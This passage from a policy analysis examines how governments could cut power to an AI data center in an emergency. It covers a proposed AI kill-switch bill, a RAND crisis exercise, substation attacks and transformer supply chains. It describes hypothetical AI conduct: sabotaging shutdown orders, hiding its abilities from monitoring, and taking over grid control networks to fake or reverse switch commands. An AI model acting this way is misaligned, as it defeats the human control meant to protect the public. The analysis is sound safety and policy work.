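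The Texas legislature wrote these rules in S.B. 6 for electricity shortages, and the law does not let ERCOT or a utility disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing. The disconnection equipment would work just as well in an AI emergency, though. To use it on a new data center, the state would mostly need legal authority, which the legislature could grant with a short amendment. S.B. 6 does not guarantee that sites connected before 2026 have the equipment.

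### A bill aimed at AI itself

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would give the government a more direct power. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, argues that no law currently guarantees that these companies can shut their systems down.

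Unlike the two electricity laws, the bill specifically covers AI incidents. These include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario." The bill also covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The company would have to preserve the model weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and officials would verify this. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review.

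Even so, the bill would leave gaps. It defines a covered company as one that offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A secretive project with no customers might therefore be exempt, although the Secretary could revise the definition. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which is slow if the danger is immediate. The bill also does not explicitly let the Secretary order a utility to disconnect the site, so if the company would not or could not stop the AI, the government would need some other authority to cut its power.

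### The cases that are left

A government might have good reason to damage equipment when the site is in another country, when its operator refuses to cooperate, or when nobody can trust the switching systems. A gap in the law is a poor reason to damage a substation at home, because a government confident that its emergency powers allow the damage could use the same powers to order the utility to open a switch.

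If the site is in another country, a government can ask the host government to have its utility disconnect the site. Damaging the equipment becomes an option only if the host refuses or cannot act. Doing so would be a use of force against another state, which international law severely restricts.

A refusal by a domestic company is easier to deal with. Even if the company owns the high-voltage equipment, the utility can open switches on its own side of the boundary. If armed staff kept the police out, the government would have a serious security problem, but it could still switch off a grid connection from outside the site. If the campus is off-grid, disconnecting or damaging public lines would not help, so officials would have to enter the site or order suppliers to stop delivering fuel.

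The last case is the most specific to AI. Operators usually open substation switches from a distant control room over a communications network. If a misaligned AI had broken into that network, it might block the command, make a closed switch appear open on the operators' screens, or close the switch again. AI software in the control room would be another reason to doubt that the switch had opened and would stay open.

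Even then, a government would send utility crews before it damaged equipment. Crews can open the switches at a substation by hand, check that they have opened, and lock them so that no remote command can close them. They take similar precautions before maintenance. The crews might need an hour or more to get there, but so would a team sent to damage the equipment. An airstrike might be quicker once a government had prepared one, but a locked switch can keep the power off for as long as necessary, and the equipment needs no replacement parts afterward.

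Manual switching fails only if crews cannot safely reach any switch that would cut the data center's power, perhaps because armed people or hostile machines control the area around a substation. The utility could then try to cut the supply from farther up the line, which would black out more customers but leave the equipment intact. If that failed too, a government might reasonably consider damaging equipment on its own soil. For the situation to get that far, an AI or people working for it would have to physically control a lot of territory, and the government might by then have more urgent problems than the data center's electricity.

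### What officials chose in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which tested how officials might respond to a similar situation. Four groups faced the same crisis in separate two-hour sessions, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security, and had to recommend what the president should do.

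The crisis began with a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their goals were unknown.

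Who was behind the attack largely determined what participants wanted to do. If it was China, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis. They thought it would be very hard to do both at once. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

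All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it. The government did not know which machines were most at risk, and it would need help from the companies that built and ran them, some of which were abroad. Because an AI might have tampered with the controls, some participants wanted shutdown switches physically built into the machines. They also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to "unplug" before the attackers reached it. The list did not address cutting off an AI's electricity.

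In the second round, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. Smith and colleagues do not report anyone proposing to cut off a data center's power, whether by opening switches or damaging substations. "Isolating" a data center could include disconnecting its electricity, but in a cyberattack it more naturally means cutting its network links.

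The omission is only weak evidence against the idea, because the sessions were short, the participants discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared, and the researchers were mainly looking for gaps in the country's readiness. Still, people with government experience turned first to selective shutdowns, and they wanted plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on the public. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others objected that this could wreck systems the country needed for its recovery and make the damage worse.

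Cutting off electricity would also have worked poorly in the scenario. Many participants thought that by the second round the AI had spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Cutting power to one data center would have stopped only the copies running there, and cutting it everywhere would have shut down the hospitals, communications and water systems that the participants were trying to protect.

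## What did the Metcalf and Moore County attacks show about fragility and repair?

The best peacetime evidence of what physical disabling does to a grid comes from attacks on two American substation sites, one at Metcalf, near San Jose, California, on April 16, 2013, and the other in Moore County, North Carolina, on December 3, 2022. Neither attack has any known connection with AI, but both caused the kind of damage that a government would have to cause. The results were very different, and the attack that did more damage cut off no customers.

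### Metcalf

PG&E's Metcalf substation helps supply Silicon Valley. The California Public Utilities Commission (2013) found damage to ten of the eleven transformers in the highest-voltage part of the site. Operators switched off all eleven to prevent further harm. *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security* (2014), by the commission's engineer Raymond Fugere, reports that the attack damaged 17 transformers and six circuit breakers across the whole substation, and that restoration cost $15.4 million.

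The damage was slightly less severe than the number 17 suggests. Each of the eleven high-voltage units handled only one of the grid's three phases, so three of them did the work of one three-phase transformer. Even so, the damage was closer to one of NERC's extreme events than to the single failure that the N-1 rule covers.

No customers lost power in the attack, according to *Regulation of Physical Security for the Electric Distribution System* (Brinkman, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a paper by the commission's staff. Grid officials rerouted power around the site and asked power plants in Silicon Valley to generate more, KPBS (2014) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The state's grid operator also asked local residents and businesses to save electricity, because it could bring less power into the area with so much equipment out of service, as Power Magazine's *Gunfire Damages Key Transmission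 Hub in California's Bay Area System* reported at the time. The substation was not fully operational for 27 days, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

Some of this was luck. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* quoted a spokeswoman for the grid operator, who called the situation manageable because it was spring and air conditioners were not running at full power. PG&E attributed the outcome to its preparation. Both explanations are probably right. Rerouting power requires other lines, which PG&E and its neighbors had built, and spare capacity on them, which varies with the weather and the time of day.

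If a government had damaged Metcalf to stop an AI project in Silicon Valley, it would have wrecked millions of dollars of equipment and alarmed the whole country, but the project's computers would have kept running.

### Moore County

The North Carolina attack disabled two Duke Energy substations at about 7 p.m. on a Saturday. More than 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Governor Offers Reward for Information on the Destruction of Electric Utility Infrastructure* (2022). The repairs cost $4.55 million, less than a third of the bill at Metcalf. Mark Aysta, Duke's head of enterprise security, gave Congress this figure in *Questions for the Record* (2023) and added that the company had no estimate of what the outage had cost the local economy.

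Some of the damage was beyond repair, a Duke manager told Insurance Journal (2022), so crews had to replace equipment before they could restore service. They worked around the clock, and Duke Energy (2022) announced that all customers had power again by the end of Wednesday, December 7, a day earlier than it had predicted. *Duke Restores Power, Hardens Grid After Substation Attack* (ENR, 2022) dates the last stage to December 8, but the company's own date is more likely to be right. According to ENR, the number of customers without power fell that day from about 35,000 in the morning to 1,200 at 4 p.m., as workers reconnected a few thousand at a time. Only around 10,000 customers had therefore got their power back before the new equipment was ready.

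One person died as a result. Karin Zoanelli had a chronic lung disease and depended on an oxygen concentrator, which stopped when the power failed. WSOC-TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026) reports that the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and found that the device's failure had precipitated it. Her death shows how an outage of a few days can kill people the attacker never thought about, even in a mostly prosperous area with working hospitals nearby.

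The outage did not spread beyond Moore County and its neighbors. The larger grid performed acceptably under the N-1 rule, and the blackout was a large consequential load loss.

### Restoring service and repairing equipment

| | Metcalf, 2013 | Moore County, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 17 transformers and 6 circuit breakers at one substation; $15.4 million | Two substations disabled; $4.55 million |
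| Customers cut off | None | About 45,000 |
| Time to restore service | No interruption | About 4 days |
| Time to repair | 27 days | About 4 days for the equipment needed to restore service |

Restoring service means getting electricity to customers again by any route, while repairing equipment means returning the damaged substation to working order. In Moore County the two happened at nearly the same time, because most customers had to wait for the equipment. At Metcalf the repairs were finished 27 days after service was restored.

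A utility has several ways to end an outage. It can reroute power over other lines, bring in temporary equipment such as a transformer on a trailer, or repair or replace what was damaged. Customers have to wait only for the quickest of these:

length of outage ≈ min(time to reroute, time to install temporary equipment, time to repair)

At Metcalf, operators rerouted power almost immediately, so the long repair made no difference to customers. But for almost a month, the operators had less room to cope with another failure. In Moore County, rerouting could help only some customers, and the outage lasted about as long as the essential repairs. The formula is approximate because rerouted power may reach some neighborhoods and not others.

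Operators could reroute power after the Metcalf attack but not after the one in Moore County. An engineer interviewed for WRAL's *What really happened?* (2023) theorized that the loss of one of the two Moore County substations did most of the harm, because the surrounding towns relied on it. Duke has not published a full technical account, but it later added ways to reroute power, which fits the theory.

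Four days was also quick for replacing large equipment. Aysta said the speed depends on whether the utility has a matching spare, since new power transformers take a long time to obtain. Without one, a much smaller attack than Metcalf could have caused a much longer outage.

Other American cases also suggest that repair costs are a poor measure of an outage's size. In July 2022 an attack on a PG&E substation in Kern County, California, did nearly $6 million of damage but cut off only 1,100 customers, according to KQED. Metcalf cost the most to repair, followed by Kern County and then Moore County, but the order is reversed for customers cut off, though three cases could line up this way by chance. In Utah in 2016 an attack on a smaller substation left 13,000 rural customers without power for up to eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power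 Physical Security*.

### Sabotage in Germany

Moore County is largely rural, but an outage in Berlin nearly matched its outage in length and number of customers affected. On January 3, 2026, an attack on cables near a power plant cut off 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in the southwest of the city and disrupted district heating. Power was not fully restored until the afternoon of January 7, according to The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026). Sabotage in September 2025 had already cut off about 50,000 Berlin households.

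The attacks of September 2026 turned out differently. On September 1, short circuits at a substation in the eastern German state of Brandenburg shut down one unit of a coal-fired power plant. That evening, an apparently deliberate short circuit at a substation near Cologne shut down five more coal-fired units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts. Neither incident caused a general outage, and the plants' owner expected the five units to be working again by the weekend, according to ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026). Over the following days, police in Saxony found 21 explosive devices near other high-voltage lines.

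The lost 4,200 megawatts were more than three times the estimated peak demand of the largest AI data center. Customers kept their power because a large grid has reserves and other plants that can raise their output. The same reserves could keep a data center on a shared grid running if a rival attacked power plants, which is a step on MAIM's escalation ladder.

Martin Braun, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Energy Economics and Energy System Technology, told The Insider that sabotage could plausibly cause serious and prolonged outages in a region of Germany. A lasting national blackout would be considerably harder to cause, because several failures would have to coincide and the remaining grid, its operators and its protection systems would all have to fail to contain them. He also said that no particular number of megawatts or substations marks the point of collapse, because the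 outcome depends on the state of the grid and on what fails together. The length of an outage depends on spare parts, logistics and practice in restoring power.

Some American experts sound more alarmed. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired FERC at the time of the Metcalf attack, told the Los Angeles Times that a coordinated attack on several substations could black out the whole region west of the Rockies. The National Academies of Sciences warned of disruptions lasting weeks or months in a 2017 report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Braun would probably accept much of this, since he also expects that regional outages could be long. They disagree mainly about how much damage it would take to cause one, and no attack so far has come close to settling that question, since all the outages in these cases stayed local.

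A regional outage would be enough for a government trying to stop a single AI project. Mazarr doubts that cutting off hundreds of sites is feasible, and doing so would be closer to the national blackout that Braun considers difficult.

### Years without an arrest

Nobody has publicly established who carried out either attack. The FBI thought that a disgruntled former employee had probably carried out the Metcalf attack, and did not class it as terrorism because no group claimed credit and it saw no sign of a political motive, according to Utility Dive. Wellinghoff called it terrorism and feared that it was a test for something larger. Ten years later, the police had still arrested no one, Marketplace (2023) reported. WSOC-TV reports that local and federal investigators have made no arrests in the Moore County case as of December 2026, four years after the attack, even though the state, the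 county and Duke offered rewards within days.

These cases show that if a government used sabotage as a warning, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, the victim might not learn for years who had sent it, even with the damaged equipment on its own soil. A state's intelligence agencies might be better at identifying another state than police have been at identifying individuals, but they would have to do it within days.

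When the September 2026 incidents began in Germany, the government had just blamed Russia for an attempted attack on an airport. Before there was much evidence, Brandenburg's interior minister said he could not rule out a foreign power. A week later the police detained a 48-year-old man. Letters claiming responsibility described the attacks as a protest against fossil fuels, according to The Insider, and investigators were still trying to find out whether the incidents were connected. Two states in a tense AI race could easily suspect each other in the same way, with much less time to correct a wrong guess.

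### Spending and rules after the attacks

Both utilities planned to spend much more on protection than on repairs. PG&E planned to spend $100 million over three years on substation security, Utility Dive reported, more than six times the cost of restoring Metcalf. Duke planned to spend $535 million over four years across its six-state territory, almost 118 times the Moore County repair bill. Aysta told Congress that customers would pay for the upgrades through their rates. Modest damage can therefore lead to large costs for a country, but the upgrades also make the next attack harder.

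In response to Metcalf, FERC ordered NERC on March 7, 2014 to write a mandatory physical security standard, and it approved the result, CIP-014, that November. Owners of major transmission substations must identify which sites could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages if an attack disabled them. They must then assess the threats to those sites and carry out a security plan, with outside experts checking the work. The last parts of the standard took effect in November 2016, more than three and a half years after the attack. Congress also passed measures to protect or restore critical electrical equipment in a grid security emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security*.

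By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical substations and found no major failures. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the grid was probably more secure than five years earlier, but not necessarily as secure as it needed to be, given the industry's own view of the risks.

Like the N-1 rule, CIP-014 protects the grid as a whole, but a county can depend heavily on a substation whose loss wouldn't threaten the grid's stability. Aysta said that Duke had ranked its sites largely by their importance to the bulk electric system and that, after the Moore County attack, it would give more weight to the effects on customers.

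States filled some of the gap. California passed a law in 2014 that required its regulator to consider security rules for local distribution networks, and in January 2019 it became the first state to adopt such rules (Battis, 2019, *Physical Security of Electric Distribution Assets*). After the Moore County attack, North Carolina made damaging energy equipment a major felony, with fines of up to $250,000 and prison terms of several years (WHQR, 2023).

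Fences and cameras can't prevent every intrusion. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking* reports that burglars entered Metcalf in August 2014, after PG&E had begun changing its security, and took tools and equipment worth $38,651. WHQR's *Energy subcommittee holds hearing after Moore County substation attacks* (2023) reports that Aysta admitted to a House subcommittee that Duke could not guarantee that an attack like the one in Moore County would never happen again. Duke has thousands of substations across nearly 100,000 square miles.

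Utilities have therefore also tried to reduce the effects of successful attacks. Duke added technology for rerouting power and is building another substation nearby so that a single failure does not cut power to thousands of people, according to Transformers Magazine's *Mystery lingers after Moore County substation attack*. It also stocks critical spares and has written emergency plans for its critical sites that record where the spares are. In the formula, the new substation shortens the time to reroute and the spares shorten the time to repair. These measures also help against storms and ordinary equipment failures, which cause far more outages than sabotage, so they are easier to justify to the customers who pay for them.

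German utilities have argued more about who should be responsible. After the September 2026 attacks, their municipal association, VKU, said that preventing sabotage was a job for the police and intelligence services, and that the government must not shift it onto companies. Another industry group, BDEW, wanted to limit how much technical information about infrastructure is public and to have more freedom to use video surveillance near critical sites. *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (Wehrmann, 2026) reports both demands.

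### Little evidence about data centers

Engineers at UNC Charlotte pointed out after the Moore County attack that such attacks are too rare for anyone to say with much confidence how vulnerable substations are. The few well-documented cases may also be unusual, since attacks that do little harm get less attention. Both American utilities were able to make repairs without further attacks on the same equipment, whereas an enemy state might strike again while crews were working.

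None of the attacks tested the supply of a large AI data center. The closest case is a small attack in Mesa, Arizona, where prosecutors accuse a man of damaging a substation that serves a nearby data center. The Phoenix Focal, a local news site, reports that he injured himself and did nearly $148,000 of damage (*Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage*, 2026). That is about 3% of the repair bill in Moore County.

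If each of the 45,000 customers in Moore County used as much power as an average American household, about 1.18 kilowatts, together they drew around 53 megawatts. The largest AI data center has nearly 20 times that capacity in computing equipment alone. Operators who could reroute enough power for a county might not be able to do so for a load that large, and if they had to choose, they would probably supply homes and hospitals first. A data center might therefore do worse after a Metcalf-sized attack than Silicon Valley's ordinary customers did in 2013.

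## How long can damage keep the power off when a state is the attacker?

A state at war can attack the same grid for weeks or years, unlike the saboteurs at Metcalf and in Moore County. NATO did this in Serbia in 1999, and Russia has been doing it in Ukraine since 2022. In both wars, engineers could often restore power quickly, at least to the most important customers. Replacing all the lost equipment took much longer, and Ukraine still hasn't finished.

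### Serbia, 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province where they were driving out ethnic Albanians. NATO's early attacks on Serbia's power supply caused only temporary outages, but in late May its attacks began to do lasting damage. Bennett and Coll (1999), in *NATO Warplanes Jolt Yugoslav Power Grid*, reported for the Washington Post that three nights of attacks had caused extensive blackouts in Serbia's three largest cities, Belgrade, Novi Sad and Niš. Millions of people had no electricity or water service.

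Estimates of the share of Serbia that lost power vary. A May 24 broadcast put it at 70% of the territory, according to OHR's *SRT News Summary, 24 May 1999* (1999), a digest by the international office overseeing the peace agreement in neighboring Bosnia. RFE/RL (1999) cited Yugoslav media reports that most of Serbia was without power and that Belgrade's water reserves had fallen below 10%. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* gives a peak of 80% and says the whole campaign destroyed 35% of the country's electric power capacity.

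The last two figures differ so much because an outage can spread well beyond the damaged equipment, and operators can often restore power to customers farther away without replacing anything. On May 28, after another night of heavy bombing, most of Belgrade and large parts of Serbia were without electricity. Democracy Now! reported that the utility had restored power to hospitals, bakeries and other priority customers in the capital by noon, although NATO had attacked the grid again that morning.

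The most important customers in Belgrade therefore waited hours for power. It is harder to say how long everyone else would have waited if the war had continued, because NATO stopped bombing on June 10, less than three weeks after the heavy attacks on the grid began. The attacks on Serbia show how much of a country can lose power at once, but they provide little evidence of how long an attacker could keep it off.

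### Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Attacks on Ukraine's power system have gone on far longer. Before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the country had about 38 gigawatts of dispatchable generation, or plants that can raise their output on demand. It lost 19 gigawatts, or half, in the first year of the war, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That figure includes plants that Russia captured, so it overstates the losses from bombing.

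*战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that outages covered 30% to 40% of Ukraine at their peak in the autumn of 2022. Repair crews relied heavily on mobile transformers and temporary fixes. After heavier attacks in the spring of 2024, Russia had occupied, damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Ukraine's dispatchable generating capacity. In a summary on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, the IEA expected a shortage of up to 6 gigawatts the following winter, when peak demand could reach 18.5 gigawatts.

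Ukraine repaired a great deal in 2025 and added small generators and batteries, but the shortage returned. In January 2026 the country was 5.2 gigawatts short of its peak demand of 18 gigawatts, or 29%, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026). Imports covered up to 1.9 gigawatts, which left 3.3 to be handled by scheduled outages. 虎嗅网 puts the gap in early 2026 at about 7 gigawatts. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Ukraine avoided a collapse of the system but remained highly vulnerable.

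The attacks continued through the autumn of 2026. In October, President Volodymyr Zelensky said there had been 76 attacks on electricity, oil and gas facilities in a week, and that at least 550,000 families had lost power in one night, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week* (Мирний, 2026) gives a higher weekly figure for November. Later that month, ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) described a Ukrainian woman's fears for her mother in Kyiv, whose apartment building depends on electricity.

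By December 4, most regions had round-the-clock outage schedules, under which neighborhoods take turns going without power (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). In and around Kyiv, some people had no electricity for up to 20 hours a day, and the published schedules had stopped working (Дунина, 2026, *20 часов без света*).

Ukraine still has most of its electricity despite these hardships. The think tank DiXi Group forecasts that 11% to 12% of the country's electricity needs, or 5.25 terawatt-hours, will go unmet this winter, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026). The shortage would reach 6.7 gigawatts at peak times and affect more than two-thirds of the winter's hours. Damage to local networks can also leave one city much worse off than the national average.

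DiXi Group expects the shortage to last until the end of March 2027 even if Russia makes no more major attacks. That would be almost four and a half years after Russia began its systematic attacks on the grid in October 2022. Individual blackouts end much sooner. On December 5, the Dnipropetrovsk region was recovering from a large blackout and going back to its outage schedule, which gave residents power for part of the day, according to Укрінформ's *На Дніпропетровщині після масштабного знеструмлення повертають графіки відключень світла* (2026).

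### How a grid recovers, and what wears it down

After a single attack, customers wait only for the quickest remedy. Over a long campaign, the pace of repair matters as well:

capacity next month = capacity this month + repairs and additions − new damage

Even slow repairs will eventually close the gap if the damage stops, but the gap keeps widening as long as new damage exceeds repairs, however good the crews are. This is why Ukraine could make real progress in 2025 and still face another winter of outages.

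Repairs need equipment, people and safe access, and Ukraine has had difficulty with all three. Its energy companies reported in January 2026 that they had used up their reserves of power transformers and other critical equipment, according to the embassy's appeal. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in November, repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish fixing it. Air raids also force crews to stop work until the all-clear, Мирний notes, and Ukraine's energy minister says that Russia strikes the crews themselves.

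Ukraine's conventional power plants are also caught in a cycle of destruction and repair, according to the analysis by Stubbe and colleagues published by the research project Green Deal Ukraina. Maxim Timchenko, the head of the energy company DTEK, says many of the plants Russia has hit will remain out of service until at least the summer of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer*, 2026). He adds that damage to the grid can interrupt service even while the plants are running.

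Electricity imported from European neighbors and equipment sent by partners have kept Ukraine's situation from becoming worse. IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) calls air defense the best protection for the grid. It also recommends stronger physical protection, better supply chains for equipment, and a less centralized system with more rooftop solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and small gas turbines. A grid with many small sources loses less when any one of them fails.

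Other governments are studying these measures. The IEA has drawn ten lessons on resilience from Ukraine for policymakers worldwide (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine's wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy resilience, IEA says*, 2026). Russia, whose energy facilities Ukraine has attacked, is also building up reserves. Its energy minister calls the grid stable but lists mobile generators and equipment stockpiles among the preparations for failures (Stanovych, *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*, 2026).

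Serbia and Ukraine are not close matches for the United States and China, the countries that matter most in the debate over MAIM. The American and Chinese grids are far larger, with more spare capacity and more repair crews. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and a government willing to risk one disguised act of sabotage against such a country might not dare to keep attacking its grid for months.

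### Have such attacks changed governments' decisions?

An attack on the electricity supply can aim to physically stop an activity that needs the power, or to make life so difficult that the government changes its policy. There is much better historical evidence that attacks achieve the first aim than the second.

*Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), by US Air Force Major Thomas Griffith, examined American air campaigns and planning against Germany and Japan in the Second World War and in the later wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He found that planners gave four reasons for attacking electricity: to lower civilian morale, to make the war more damaging for political leaders, to hamper the enemy's forces and to slow war production.

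Only the last of these held up. Lower morale did not change what governments did, because leaders had usually begun their wars with strong resolve and were unwilling to give up over a loss of electricity. Political leaders and armed forces had also prepared for outages and could work without the national grid. War production did suffer, but Griffith thought this mattered only in a long war against a country that made its own weapons and had no outside help. He weighed this small benefit against civilian deaths, disease and international condemnation, and advised the United States not to attack national electrical systems in the near future.

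A critic could object that these campaigns destroyed much besides electricity, and that the combined damage may have had a greater effect than the separate losses added together. Griffith replies that his evidence comes from those combined campaigns. In North Vietnam, for instance, he found no sign that the loss of electricity had weakened air defenses, strained fuel supplies by making people run generators, or reduced imports. He adds that studying electricity alone should overstate its importance, because doing so ignores other ways a country can compensate.

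That is a good answer on military effects, but his evidence on leaders' decisions is thinner. He had only a handful of wars to study, all the campaigns were American, and each war's outcome had many possible causes.

Serbia, five years later, is a harder case for his view. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on June 3, ten days after the major blackouts of May 24. He and other officials later explained that they had expected much heavier bombing if they refused. Losing power for a long time was probably one of their greatest worries, because most Serbian homes needed electricity for heating and the next winter would have been very hard.

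However, much else had changed by June. Russia, which Serbia had counted on for support, had endorsed the terms. NATO countries were talking more openly about a ground invasion, and the agreement gave Milošević a few concessions he could present as a success. NATO had also been bombing bridges, refineries and factories for over two months. The attacks on the grid may well have helped to persuade him, but only as part of a large air war and mostly through fear of what would come next.

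More than four years of attacks have not made Ukraine's government accept Russia's terms, which supports Griffith's conclusion. But the attacks have made electricity a subject of bargaining. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced an "energy ceasefire," and Kyiv at first held back from answering Russian strikes in kind, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Zelensky's count of 76 attacks covers the week after the announcement. Ukraine has since resumed its own strikes.

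This history weakens the case for punishment by blackout under MAIM. A government that believes its survival depends on superintelligence would have at least as much resolve as the governments Griffith studied. Denial comes closer to the one aim he thought achievable, because a data center, like a weapons factory, depends on electricity for its output. But he found cutting that output useful only in a long war against an isolated country, and the leading AI powers have trading partners and, in most cases, allies.

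### Why replacement can take years

A country at peace has safe repair crews and open ports, but its weak point is the supply of large transformers. Manufacturers build these to order for a particular voltage and site, so a utility without a matching spare may have to join a long queue for a replacement.

In the second quarter of 2025, the average US delivery time for a power transformer, the large kind used on the high-voltage grid, was 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, according to a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited by the law firm Foley. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reports that waiting times had doubled or tripled since 2019. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units had reached as much as four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026).

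Other figures are lower. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* reports that delivery in 2026 still takes more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* also notes some recent improvement. These estimates do not necessarily conflict, since one is an average, another a maximum and the others minimums. Together they suggest that a utility ordering a large transformer today can expect to wait one to four years.

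Much of that time is spent in the queue:

time in the queue ≈ orders ahead of yours ÷ units built per year

If a factory builds 50 transformers a year and has 100 on order, a new customer would wait two years before work began. After an attack, a government could ask or order manufacturers to serve the damaged utility first, and other customers might agree to give up their places. Published delivery times are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast for a single urgent replacement. That would change if many utilities needed replacements at once, because they could not all be served first.

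The wait for new transformers is long because demand has grown faster than manufacturing capacity. US demand rose 116% for substation transformers between 2019 and 2025, and 274% for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by pv magazine. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 would fall about 30% short of demand. Prices have risen about 77% since 2019.

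The United States also depends heavily on foreign factories for transformers. Imports were expected to supply 80% of the country's power transformers in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie analyst cited in Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?*. Imports shorten the wait for a transformer in peacetime, but they could stop arriving in a war if a supplier took the other side, needed the equipment at home or could not ship it safely.

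Transformer manufacturers have announced nearly $1.8 billion of new North American factories, Power Magazine reports. Rystad Energy expects new plants worldwide, led by those in the United States, to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (roughly 200 gigawatts) of annual capacity in 2026. This should help, but new factories take time to reach full output, and some buyers are growing just as quickly.

### Data centers in the queue

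AI data centers are among those buyers, but they did not create the shortage alone. Wood Mackenzie attributes the fastest growth in demand to renewable energy, since every new solar or wind farm needs a transformer to connect to the grid. Aging equipment, electric vehicles and new factories also add to demand.

Still, data centers' share is growing quickly. The US market for their electrical equipment could rise from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, according to *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026). By late April, developers had announced $600 billion of new projects for very large data centers in 2026. Power Magazine cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that demand from data centers, factories and vehicle charging will worsen the shortage of one common type of smaller transformer.

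The AI industry has thus helped lengthen the transformer queue that it would have to join after an attack, but it would have some advantages over other buyers. Developers reserve factory slots well in advance, and the owner of a large site could easily outbid a small-town utility. A company building several campuses may also have transformers on order that it could send to a damaged site, if the voltage and design matched. A town that lost power in the same attack would have none of these advantages, so it could wait longer for replacements than the data center.

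### Sharing spares

Utilities can avoid the queue by keeping spares, which are expensive and may sit unused for decades. Sharing them lowers the cost. In the United States, the Edison Electric Institute, an association of utilities, has run a Spare Transformer Equipment Program since 2006. Participating utilities agree to sell spares to any member that loses a substation in a terrorist attack if the president has declared an emergency. Grid Assurance, a company that several utilities founded, stores spare equipment for its subscribers.

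Suppose ten utilities use the same type of transformer and each has a 5% chance of needing a replacement in a given year. If each kept its own spare, they would have to buy ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that no more than two utilities need one in the same year is

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.99

so two shared spares would be enough in about 99 years out of 100. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why pools are attractive for ordinary failures and isolated sabotage.

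In a war, a campaign against a whole grid can damage many utilities' equipment in the same week, which would exhaust a shared pool of spares sized for independent failures. Governments that worry about such a campaign would need larger national reserves, more standardized designs so that each spare fits more sites, or agreements with allies. Ukraine's partners have in effect been acting as its pool, but its stocks had still run out by January 2026.

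### From days to years

| Time until normal supply | Conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No outage, or hours | Operators can reroute power | Metcalf; hospitals in Belgrade in May 1999 |
| Days | Customers must wait for repairs, but crews have spares and can work safely | Moore County; Berlin in January 2026 |
| Months | Damage is widespread, stocks are low, or attacks resume during repairs | Ukrainian power plants out of service until summer 2027 |
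| Years | A state keeps attacking the grid, or a site has no spare, no other route and a long wait for a new transformer | Ukraine since 2022, for the campaign; none of these cases, for the long wait |

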